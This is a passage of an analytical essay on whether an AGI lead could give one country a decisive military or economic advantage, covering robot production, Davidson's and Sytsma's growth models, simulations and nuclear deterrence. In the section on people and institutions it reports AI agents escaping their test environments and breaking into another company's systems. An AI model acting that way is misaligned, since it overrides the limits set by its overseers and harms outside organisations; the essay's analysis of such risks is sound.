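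Robot parts would be the next difficulty. A humanoid robot needs precision gears, called reducers, that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at each joint. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, so production could not exceed about 500,000 humanoids a year even if robots got all of them. However, reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think production could grow ten- to thirtyfold if demand surged.

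If such a surge began at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years, but he assumes that AGI does the work, while Denain and Rivière assume human managers and engineers and leave out robots that build robots. Drones would come sooner, since about 16 million were made in 2025 and production could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030 without serious obstacles. Drones are therefore more promising than humanoids for a country that wants to use a short lead in AI.

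### People and institutions

An armed force may not accept what better factories produce. Fearon cites two theorems, which no AGI could get round, to support his point that large organisations are hard to change. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a few modest conditions all at once. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no method of choosing among three or more possible outcomes, apart from dictatorship, can ensure that people never gain by misstating their preferences.

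These results matter less to a navy than to a parliament, because an admiral can give an order. But the admiral still relies on reports from subordinates, and officers whose submarines would be replaced by the new drones have a reason to understate how well the drones work. AGI could check their reports against the test data, but the conflict of interest would remain as long as those officers ran the tests.

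In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

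In the newer essay, Kapoor and colleagues treat such a bottleneck as the starting point for analysis, and ask whether computer simulation or reformed regulators could speed up drug trials. The same question applies to weapons. A frightened government can waive its own rules quickly, so peacetime delays are a poor guide to what it would do in a race. Design may not be instant yet either. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

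Binder replies that slow adoption would only postpone an industrial explosion. Since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he considers a few years' delay negligible. That is fair if the question is whether the explosion will happen, but a delay of a few years matters a great deal to a country with a three-month lead.

A government could avoid much of the resistance by setting up new factories and military units run by AI from the start, with few people in them. It would then depend heavily on the AI following instructions. Parrack recounts that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misconduct by its agents. Such incidents might make a government want to keep people in its weapons factories, even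 if they slowed production.

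## Economic growth: whether the leading country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a country whose factories could build more factories might come to dominate its rivals without attacking anyone. If AGI made economic growth keep accelerating, he thinks the leading country's share of world output could eventually pass 99 percent, which would give it a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. This is close to what Sytsma of RAND calls a decisive economic advantage, a lead that economic feedback keeps widening. Davidson calls the essay speculative, and it covers only economic factors, not whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

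### Constant and accelerating growth

If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and it still will be after both have doubled.

The ratio does change if larger economies grow faster because they are larger. Davidson expects this after AGI because a country could then turn output into more labour, in the form of chips and robots, and the extra labour would produce more output. A simple equation for such growth is

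dY/dt = Y^(1+e)

where Y is output, t is time, and e measures how strongly size speeds up growth. Each economy's growth rate is Y^e. If e is 0, all economies grow at the same rate. If e is 0.5, an economy of size 2 grows about 41 percent faster than one of size 1. An economy that starts at size Y₀ will have reached, by time t,

Y(t) = (Y₀^(−e) − e × t)^(−1/e)

The table shows two economies that start at 2 and 1, with e = 0.5.

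| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 23 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 1.3 | 307 | 8 | 38 |

The smaller economy reaches size 2 at time 0.59 and then follows the larger one's path with that delay. As with Kokotajlo's two cars, the lead in time stays the same while the gap widens. In Davidson's example, one country's economy is 50 percent larger than another's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth of about 3 percent a year. If both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the other.

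No real economy follows this equation to infinity, which the larger economy in the table would reach at time 1.41. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of the same kind, with e = 1, to two thousand years of world population. As *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts, their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population that day was a little over eight billion. Davidson's graphs also use e = 1, but he expects growth to stop once technology reaches its limits. The other countries would then catch up.

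### Resources in space

The leader might prevent this by taking resources that nobody owns yet, such as the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. Suppose the leader produces 90 percent of world output when space industry becomes practical, and takes 90 percent of the solar system's resources. It would still have those resources after other countries had matched its technology. Davidson argues that a temporary economic lead could become permanent in this way, even if the leader took resources only in proportion to its output. *How to make the future better* warns that a single company could do the same.

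A country with 60 percent of world output might get over 90 percent of the resources in space if arriving first allowed it to take much more than its share. Davidson leaves open whether it would. Jordan Stone, who studies how AI affects the space industry, replied to Davidson that space might have first-mover advantages. A Forethought podcast discusses several, including scarce orbital slots and the ability to build with material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. But other countries could watch a space industry being built and start their own. In a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Davidson guesses that growth on Earth might have given one country a decisive advantage before space mattered.

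### Whether growth would accelerate

Few economists expect anything like this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots can do nearly all industrial work. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for 2050 was growth of 3.5 percent a year, a rate at which an economy takes 20 years to double.

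Growth theory predicts faster growth if machines can do almost everything. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines build machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research alone might not. In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth approaches infinity within six years if AI does all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) cites a 2001 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that growth would reach 45 percent a year if AI could do every human task. At that rate, output would double every 22 months.

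These results differ so much mainly because of the tasks that machines cannot yet do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks "weak links". Suppose production takes ten equally important tasks and machines become infinitely good at nine of them. In a simple version of their model, output rises only tenfold, because people still do the tenth task at the old pace. When Jones and Tonetti fit the full model to American history, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060.

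This is a good reason to doubt that growth would take off as soon as AI could do office work. It is less persuasive if the world has both AGI and capable robots, because few weak links would remain. Even if weak links limited growth, they might not protect rivals. If the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, increased its output tenfold while output elsewhere stayed the same, its share would rise to 77 percent.

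### Getting to half of world output

In Davidson's model, a country with a quarter of world output cannot outgrow the rest if the rest trade with one another, because they then grow like a single economy three times its size. With e = 0.5 and starting sizes of 1 and 3, the country's share falls from 25 percent to about 2 percent by time 1. To outgrow the rest, a country or trading bloc must start with more than half of world output.

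Davidson suggests two ways to reach a majority of world output. The United States could form a bloc with its allies. By his figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 percent of world output, a bare majority that the bloc would lose if almost any member left. Alternatively, the leader's share could jump when it gets AGI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. A similar increase relative to other countries would take the United States to about 72 percent, or China to about 67 percent. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and it never came close to producing half of world output, even though it industrialised first.

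The model also treats a larger economy as if it were ahead in time. The American economy is about 25 percent larger than China's, a gap equal to about seven and a half years of growth at 3 percent. If output came to double every two years, a lead of seven and a half years would make the American economy about 13 times as large as China's. But this assumes that each country can use only the technology it develops itself. If both use much the same technology, the gap depends on how much earlier one of them automates its economy. At that pace, a three-month lead would give a country only 9 percent more output.

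Automation might even help China catch up. In a simulation in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), the United States stays ahead while AI assists workers. Once AI can produce things independently, the number of AI agents matters more, and China may narrow the gap or overtake the United States. China's shortage of chips would make that difficult for now.

### Trade as a channel of catch-up

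Davidson takes the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology more seriously than any other. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. A leader that wanted to outgrow the world would have to prevent such copying, which is hard to do while trading, because customers can take a robot apart or distil an AI they pay to use.

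Trade would also move production abroad. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a lot by doing business there. In Davidson's example, American AIs teach German workers to build better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany too.

Who gets the gain depends on competition. If AI raises a factory's yearly output from $10 million to $30 million, a company with a monopoly on such AI could charge nearly $20 million a year for it. If several companies offered equally good AI, the price would fall towards the cost of running it, and the factory would keep most of the gain.

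To stop all this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales. Davidson thinks the United States could probably outgrow the world with a determined, well-coordinated effort, but he is unsure that it would. He thinks it most likely that the United States and its allies will extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Current policy is partly consistent with this. The Council of Economic Advisers describes a strategy of dominance through technology exports, along with Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. Such exports might help the bloc outgrow China, but they would also help America's partners keep up with the United States.

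Those partners might worry that they would be outgrown in turn. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. He replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together. But the United States would produce almost half of this bloc's output, so its allies could reasonably still fear that it would outgrow them.

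Breaking off trade would be expensive too, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its former level, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. But the losses might be unequal. If a country with 60 percent of world output fell to a third of its former output while the others fell to half of theirs, the two sides would produce the same amount. Davidson finds a gradual separation more plausible. He adds that a country might accept a temporary loss if its economy would soon double every year or faster.

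### How much head start is enough

Kokotajlo told Davidson that copying would matter much less than he feared. Kokotajlo thought a lead of years would certainly let even a small country outgrow the world, and a lead of months might, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. Foreign engineers working at human speed would still need months to work out how a new machine was made, and if the leader's technology were advancing 100 times faster than normal, the machine would be obsolete by then.

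Davidson replied that if AI speeds up invention, it should speed up copying too. He was assuming that followers would have AI almost as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was assuming they would have much worse AI or none.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) suggests modelling a country that imports AI as gradually converging on the world's best technology. The speed depends on such things as openness to trade and the skills of its workers. If the follower closes the gap at a rate ρ while the frontier grows at a rate g, its technology settles at a fraction

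ρ / (ρ + g)

of the frontier. With ρ at 10 percent a year and g at 2 percent, the follower settles at 83 percent. If the frontier doubles every year and copying is no faster than before, it settles at 13 percent. To stay at 83 percent, it would have to copy about 35 times faster.

Davidson accepted that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster. A follower might then copy too slowly to keep up. But software progress would eventually level off, and the follower would soon have equally good AI. If factories still took years to multiply, the follower could catch up in industry too. Kokotajlo expected factories to multiply so quickly that the leader would have more than half of the world's useful industry by the time the follower's AI was as good.

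The table shows how fast the leader's output would have to double to reach half of the world total within its head start, if output elsewhere did not grow. Kokotajlo's example of a small country was Israel, which produces about 0.5 percent of world output.

| Head start | United States, from 25 percent | Israel, from 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 58 days | 12 days |
| 6 months | 115 days | 24 days |
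| 1 year | 230 days | 48 days |
| 2 years | 461 days | 96 days |

Binder estimated one doubling a year with existing technology, which would be fast enough only for the United States with a two-year lead. Kokotajlo's case therefore depends on new kinds of manufacturing. He put the chance that superintelligent AIs could design and build something like nanobots in under three months at between 5 and 50 percent. He also granted that if Israel had only 5 percent of the world's AI computing, the United States would probably catch up quickly.

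A single company would find it even harder to outgrow the rest of the world. In Davidson's example, the company has the best AI to itself and $1 trillion worth of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion worth. To overtake the rest in nine months, its factories and machines would have to double every month. Davidson thought this unlikely. After the exchange with Kokotajlo, he found it more plausible but would still have bet against it.

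### Embargoes, taxes and force

Other governments would see what was happening in time to respond unless growth were extremely fast. If the United States doubled its output every year while other countries grew by 3 percent, it would produce half of world output after about 20 months and 90 percent after five years.

An embargo could hurt the leader most where it depends on a single supplier, such as the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson thinks ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with a rival AI developer instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could hack ASML, buy it, or hire away its employees and suppliers. But ASML keeps important secrets on offline computers and in its engineers' heads. Davidson thinks replacing its machines would take many months even with much better AI, and that delay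 could use up most of a short lead.

Governments can also tax factories on their own soil, whoever owns them. Kokotajlo compared foreign-owned robot factories to the mines and railways that Europeans built in their colonies while still dominating the local people. But European powers controlled those governments by force. Germany could tax American robot factories unless the United States could coerce it.

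Even a country that had outgrown all the others might not be able to dictate to them. Winter-Levy pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked this.

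## A two-economy model of when a lead grows and when it shrinks

In Davidson's equation a larger economy grows faster, and nothing helps a smaller one catch up. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which RAND published in February 2026, models both forces that widen the gap between a leader and a follower and forces that close it. Whether the lead grows depends on which are stronger.

A widening lead counts as a decisive economic advantage only if the follower also has no policy that could restore the balance in time to matter. A country only 10 percent ahead could have this advantage, while one ten times as rich as its rival would lack it if the gap were closing. The advantage does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone, and a big enough shock could end it.

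### Three gaps and their equations

The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in three things:

- technology (Δx), meaning how much each unit of work produces, whether a person or an AI does it
- deployment (Δz), meaning how much AI adds to the labour force
- hardware (Δh), meaning the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's amount to the follower's. A gap of 0 means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, 1 means it has 2.7 times as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one doubling and sixteenfold after two.

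The equations give the yearly change in each gap:

dΔx/dt = φ + λx Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

Δy is the gap in income per person. If investment responds quickly, Δy equals Δx + Δz, or Δx + Δh when hardware limits deployment. If investment responds slowly, a new lead in technology or deployment produces only 70 percent of that gap at first, and the rest follows as the leader accumulates capital.

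| Coefficient | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Technology feedback: how fast the technology gap closes (if negative) or widens (if positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes as the follower adopts AI and the leader runs out of new uses | −0.36 to −0.09 |
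| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning by doing: how much wider use of AI improves the leader's technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a lack of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much a lead in income adds to the lead in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

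A country cannot learn from AI that it lacks the hardware to run, so only the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps contributes to learning. If the leader's advantage in deployment outgrows its advantage in hardware, the τ term slows the deployment advantage. Sytsma calls hardware "binding" in this case, but the τ term compares the two gaps rather than measuring how much hardware each country has. If both countries had more chips than they could use, the hardware gap would be 0 and the model would still hold back any lead in deployment.

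Suppose that technology feedback is the only force at work. The gap after t years is then its starting value times e^(λx t). With λx at −0.14, it halves in

ln 2 / 0.14 = 0.693 / 0.14 ≈ 5 years

If the leader's technology started four times as good as the follower's, it would be only twice as good after five years and 1.4 times as good after ten. With λx at +0.14, the gap would double every five years instead, so technology that started twice as good would be four times as good after five years and 16 times as good after ten.

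### Three routes to divergence

Once the head start has faded, φ, ξ and ψ are 0 and the other coefficients determine what happens. If λx is positive, the technology gap grows even without help from deployment or hardware, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion.

If λx is negative, a gap can still grow through a "deployment flywheel", in which wider use of AI improves the technology and better technology leads to wider use. Suppose the leader has ample hardware and a deployment gap of D. Learning from deployment widens the technology gap by βD a year, while catch-up narrows it by |λx|Δx. The two balance when the technology gap is βD/|λx|. By the same reasoning, a technology gap of that size can sustain a deployment gap of

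βρD / (λx λz)

If this is larger than D, each trip round the loop makes the gap bigger. The condition for growth is therefore

βρ > λx λz

The last route is a "hardware moat". The leader invests its extra income in hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn more and earn still more. When hardware limits deployment, the hardware equation becomes

dΔh/dt = μΔx + (λh + μ)Δh

A hardware gap of H sustains a technology gap of βH/|λx|, and the income from that technology sustains a hardware gap of βμH / (λx(λh + μ)). The gap grows if

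βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Slow investment leaves both conditions unchanged. It delays the growth of the income gap but does not prevent it.

### A gap that looks stable

One of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the "stable gap", shows how much can depend on hardware. All three gaps would close at 15 percent a year if nothing sustained them, so λx, λz and λh are −0.15. The values of β, ρ and μ are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.05.

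With ample hardware, βρ (0.08) exceeds λxλz (0.0225), so the gap grows. With binding hardware, βμ (0.01) is less than λx(λh + μ) (0.015), so the gap stays bounded. The table starts from a gap of 0.25 in technology, deployment and hardware, roughly what a six-month head start of average strength produces. It also assumes that investment responds quickly.

| Years after the head start | Leader's income as a multiple of the follower's, ample hardware | The same, binding hardware |
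|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 7 | 1.55 |
| 20 | About 1,500 | 1.43 |

With these coefficients, hardware becomes the limiting factor almost immediately, because the lead in deployment grows faster than the lead in hardware. The "stable" gap is shrinking, but it would take about 32 years to halve, so people at the time could easily think it was permanent.

Such a gap would also be hard to distinguish from a growing one. If μ were 0.065 instead of 0.05, the hardware moat condition would hold and the leader would count as having a decisive economic advantage, but the gap would take about 650 years to double. The conditions determine whether a gap eventually grows or shrinks, and close to the dividing line the difference has no practical importance.

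### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times. Each run covered 20 years and drew its coefficients at random from the ranges above, with every value in a range equally likely. Sytsma divided the runs equally among eight scenarios, which combined a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months with fast or slow investment.

In this model, a three-month head start means that φ, ξ and ψ widen the gaps at full strength for three months and then fade. It does not mean that the follower is three months behind. With an average draw of 0.5 a year, this puts the leader about 13 percent ahead in each of the three quantities. The strongest two-year head start puts the leader at more than seven times the follower's level in each.

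Sytsma separately counts the runs in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year for 20 years. If such a leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware for one year, the follower would have to spend its entire output for ten years to match it.

| Head start | Investment | Gap eventually shrinks | Gap grows, but not to a hundredfold | Gap reaches a hundredfold |
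|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The gap reached a hundredfold in 2,024 of the 4,000 runs. A longer head start made this more common but hardly changed how often the gap shrank, because none of the conditions for growth depends on the head start. In runs where the gap grew but did not reach a hundredfold, the leader was on average only 30 percent richer after 20 years, so many of these "decisive" advantages would not look decisive at the time.

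Technology feedback was positive in 1,942 of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, or 96 percent. Of the other 82, the hardware moat accounted for 80 and the flywheel for two. The 96 percent includes runs in which the other loops also helped, so it does not isolate the effect of technology feedback. In a newsletter post also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about ten years with positive technology feedback and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with positive feedback took as little as three years.

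The flywheel is rare because hardware seldom stays ample while it operates. In most runs the lead in deployment soon outgrows the lead in hardware, and the gap then keeps growing only if the hardware moat condition also holds. Sytsma partly attributes the flywheel's rarity to its need for an unusual combination of coefficients, but the flywheel condition itself is easy to meet, since βρ exceeds λxλz in about 86 percent of draws with negative technology feedback.

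The results in *Decisive Economic Advantage* are consistent with one another except for two errors too small to affect any conclusion. With a 24-month head start and slow investment, the share of growing gaps that reached a hundredfold should be 73.2 percent rather than the printed 72.2 percent. The percentages for interventions without positive technology feedback fit 83 runs, not 82.

### Early and late interventions

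Sytsma then asked whether the follower could have prevented the hundredfold gaps. In the main test, the follower adopts a policy once the leader's income is five times its own and keeps it in place until year 20.

One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's supply of chips and other equipment. At medium strength it cuts β and μ by 20 percent, raises τ by 40 percent, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. At medium strength it cuts β by 10 percent and ρ by 20 percent, and lowers λz by 0.02. The changes are half as large in the weak version of each policy and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

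| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gaps avoided, positive technology feedback | Hundredfold gaps avoided, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

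When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed it by an average of 1.3 years with positive technology feedback and 6.9 years without. With positive technology feedback, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower applied it early, but its success rate fell quickly as the gap widened.

The policies do poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because they are mild. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while the average positive draw is 0.25. If technology feedback were the only force, a fivefold lead would take 4.2 years to become hundredfold at 0.25 and 5.5 years at 0.19. That 1.3-year difference happens to match the average delay in the simulations. A follower that could cut technology feedback by 0.3, perhaps by sabotaging the leader's research, would do far better. The simulations do not show whether any real policy could do that.

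Sytsma concludes that early action beats stronger action taken later, whatever drives the gap. This fits the runs with positive technology feedback better than the others, where strength clearly mattered as well as timing. In those other runs, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it worked three times as often as weak denial.

It is also unclear how a follower would carry out either policy. Full-stack denial resembles American export controls, which the leader imposes on the follower. A country with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such controls only if it supplied something the leader could not replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines. By the time the gap is fivefold, the leader has probably had the money and the motive to find another supplier.

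### How the ranges shape the results

Technology feedback, λx, is drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5 percent of draws (0.50/0.80) are positive. With these ranges, a positive λx always makes the gap grow, because λz is always negative and λh + μ is never above 0. The sampling therefore guaranteed that the gap would grow in well over half the runs.

The share of simulations in which the lead shrank follows almost as directly. When hardware is binding, the moat condition fails for about 53 percent of draws with negative technology feedback. The draws that fail make up 20 percent of all draws, close to the 20.0 to 23.6 percent found in the simulations.

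About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs must have had positive technology feedback, and 1,942 of them, or 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Only about 5 percent of the other runs did. Someone who thought there was a 30 percent chance of positive technology feedback, but accepted the model's other ranges, should expect a hundredfold gap in about 27 percent of cases instead of 51 percent. At a 10 percent chance, the figure falls to 13 percent.

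Sytsma warns that the simulations are not forecasts, but the newsletter post cites the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap, between 40 and 60 percent, as evidence that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". Much of the disagreement is over whether positive technology feedback is an exceptional assumption, and the simulations cannot settle that because the feedback was one of their inputs. The 5 percent figure is in a way more informative, because it shows that extreme gaps are possible without an intelligence explosion, though uncommon even with generous values for the other feedbacks.

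Some of the other ranges have an empirical basis. Sytsma took the speed of technological catch-up from studies of how quickly research loses its value, and the speed of deployment catch-up from the spread of smartphones, which went from 10 to 50 percent of people in about four years. Sytsma acknowledges that β and ρ have no comparable basis. Even their middle value of 0.5 implies a very strong effect. With β at 0.5, a leader that used twice as much AI as its rival, and had the hardware for it, would improve its relative technology by about 41 percent a year through learning alone.

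### Where the upper limit of 0.5 comes from

Sytsma based the top of the range for technology feedback on Eth and Davidson's work on automated AI research. AI software has recently been doubling in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of ln 2/0.5, or about 1.4 a year. Suppose automated research makes progress four times as fast, but only for the leader. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives imitation. The leader then pulls ahead by

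0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53 a year

which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

This result is the speed at which the gap widens, but the model uses it as λx, which multiplies the gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, where the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. At a gap of 0.1, a λx of 0.5 widens the gap by only 0.05 a year. At a gap of 4.6, the same λx widens the gap by 2.3 a year, which means the leader's relative technology improves tenfold a year. The mistake is easy to miss because both quantities are in units per year.

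A steady advantage of 0.53 a year would be better counted as part of φ, the head start in technology, because the advantage lasts only until the follower automates its own research. The leader's technology would become a hundred times as good as the follower's if that took nearly nine years, but about 14 percent better if it took three months.

None of this shows that technology feedback must be negative. If two countries accelerate like Kokotajlo's two cars, and the pace of progress doubles every five years, the gap between them also doubles every five years, which gives a λx of 0.14. Imitation could offset this growth.

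But the model measures only the size of the gap, so it doesn't distinguish a follower that stays six months behind from one that falls further behind in time. This difference affects whether the advantage is decisive, because a follower that stays six months behind will have the leader's current income in six months.

### Catch-up that strengthens as the gap grows

Because the model's equations are linear, a growing gap never stops growing. Sytsma notes that if catch-up became stronger as the gap widened, some gaps that grow in the model would shrink instead, and others would level off at a very large but finite size. It is plausible that catch-up strengthens in this way, since a follower that is far behind has more to copy.

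The final gap would be finite but could still be enormous, depending on how quickly catch-up strengthens. Suppose technology feedback is 0.3 when the countries are level, and falls by 0.1 for each unit of the gap. The feedback reaches 0 at a gap of 3, so the leader's technology ends up about 20 times as good as the follower's. If the feedback fell by only 0.05 per unit, the leader's technology would end up about 400 times as good.

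A model by the economist Li Gan has much faster catch-up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates the follower's own research from what it learns from the leader. Learning from the leader closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, about 1.28 a year, which is more than four times the fastest rate in Sytsma's range. If the leader advances at a constant speed ν and the follower's own research at a constant speed a, the gap settles at

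(ν − a) / δ

where δ is the rate of learning from the leader. For a leader that is faster than the follower's own research, the gap is then neither 0 nor infinite. It does not settle in this way if the leader keeps accelerating.

In the "stable gap" case, catch-up at Gan's rate would make the lead shrink even with ample hardware, because λxλz would be 0.19 and βρ is only 0.08. The comparison is rough because Gan measures capability on a different scale. The 10.6 percent also comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project rather than an estimate from data. In that scenario, a follower six months behind would need a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

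Data on AI companies offer some support for catch-up. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses records from LM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Developers improved more in the categories where they trailed competitors, and the top of the ranking became more crowded. Developers also kept their particular strengths, so they were not all converging on the same model.

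We would expect this if λx were negative among companies today. Raman and colleagues also found that usage became more spread out across developers, which is some evidence against a strong deployment flywheel, as that should concentrate users on the leader. But companies may find it easier to hire one another's staff and study one another's products than rival countries would after AGI. Users' votes also may not reflect improvements in work that few users can judge, such as AI research.

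### Labour, blocs and reliable AI

The model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so no remaining human task holds production back. An appendix relaxes this assumption. While AI does only a little of the work, adding more AI raises output less, which weakens every loop that runs through deployment. In the "stable gap" case with ample hardware, the flywheel would stop working if this effect cut its strength by more than about 72 percent, because βρ would then fall below 0.0225. The flywheel would regain its strength as AI took over more of the work. Human bottlenecks would therefore delay divergence by this route, but would not prevent it if AI eventually did nearly everything.

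The model also has only two blocs, so no third party can supply the follower with chips, join an alliance against the leader or sell to both sides. Trade matters only through its effect on how quickly the gaps close. The leader starts ahead of the follower, or level with it, in technology, deployment and hardware. This fits the United States and China poorly if hardware includes energy as well as chips. Sytsma's post points out that China's ability to deploy AI and build infrastructure on a large scale might give it an advantage even without the best models.

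The model ignores population too, since it measures income per person. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a hundredfold American lead in income per person would be about a 25-fold lead in total output. The countries in the simulations start level, but by Davidson's figure, American income per person is already about five times China's. That is the gap at which the follower begins to act in the main intervention test.

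Finally, Sytsma assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want. Loss of control, one of the five channels that CNAS lists, could make the feedbacks in the model work against the leader. A country that deploys AI faster gains more from learning by doing, but more of its economy then depends on systems that might fail together. A serious fault could force the leader to shut down much of its AI while a slower follower kept producing with human workers.

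## Nuclear retaliation: whether a temporary lead could be made permanent

A lead that rivals would close within two years could still become permanent if the leader used those two years to stop them. It could order them to give up their AI chips and admit inspectors, and attack any country that refused. The United States tried a milder version of this in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It proposed that an international authority take control of all dangerous atomic work, with inspections and penalties for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and had its own bomb by 1949.

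China and Russia could refuse a similar demand today because they have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. This depends on how many weapons would survive the attack, not on which side has more beforehand. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani and Winter-Levy explained that countries protect their weapons in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons among hardened silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, which the United States considered politically impossible on its own roads.

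Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A country with subnuclear dominance could win conventional wars and cripple a rival's computers, but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation against its cities. Only a country with a strategic monopoly would be free of that threat and able to shut down a nuclear power's AI programme by force.

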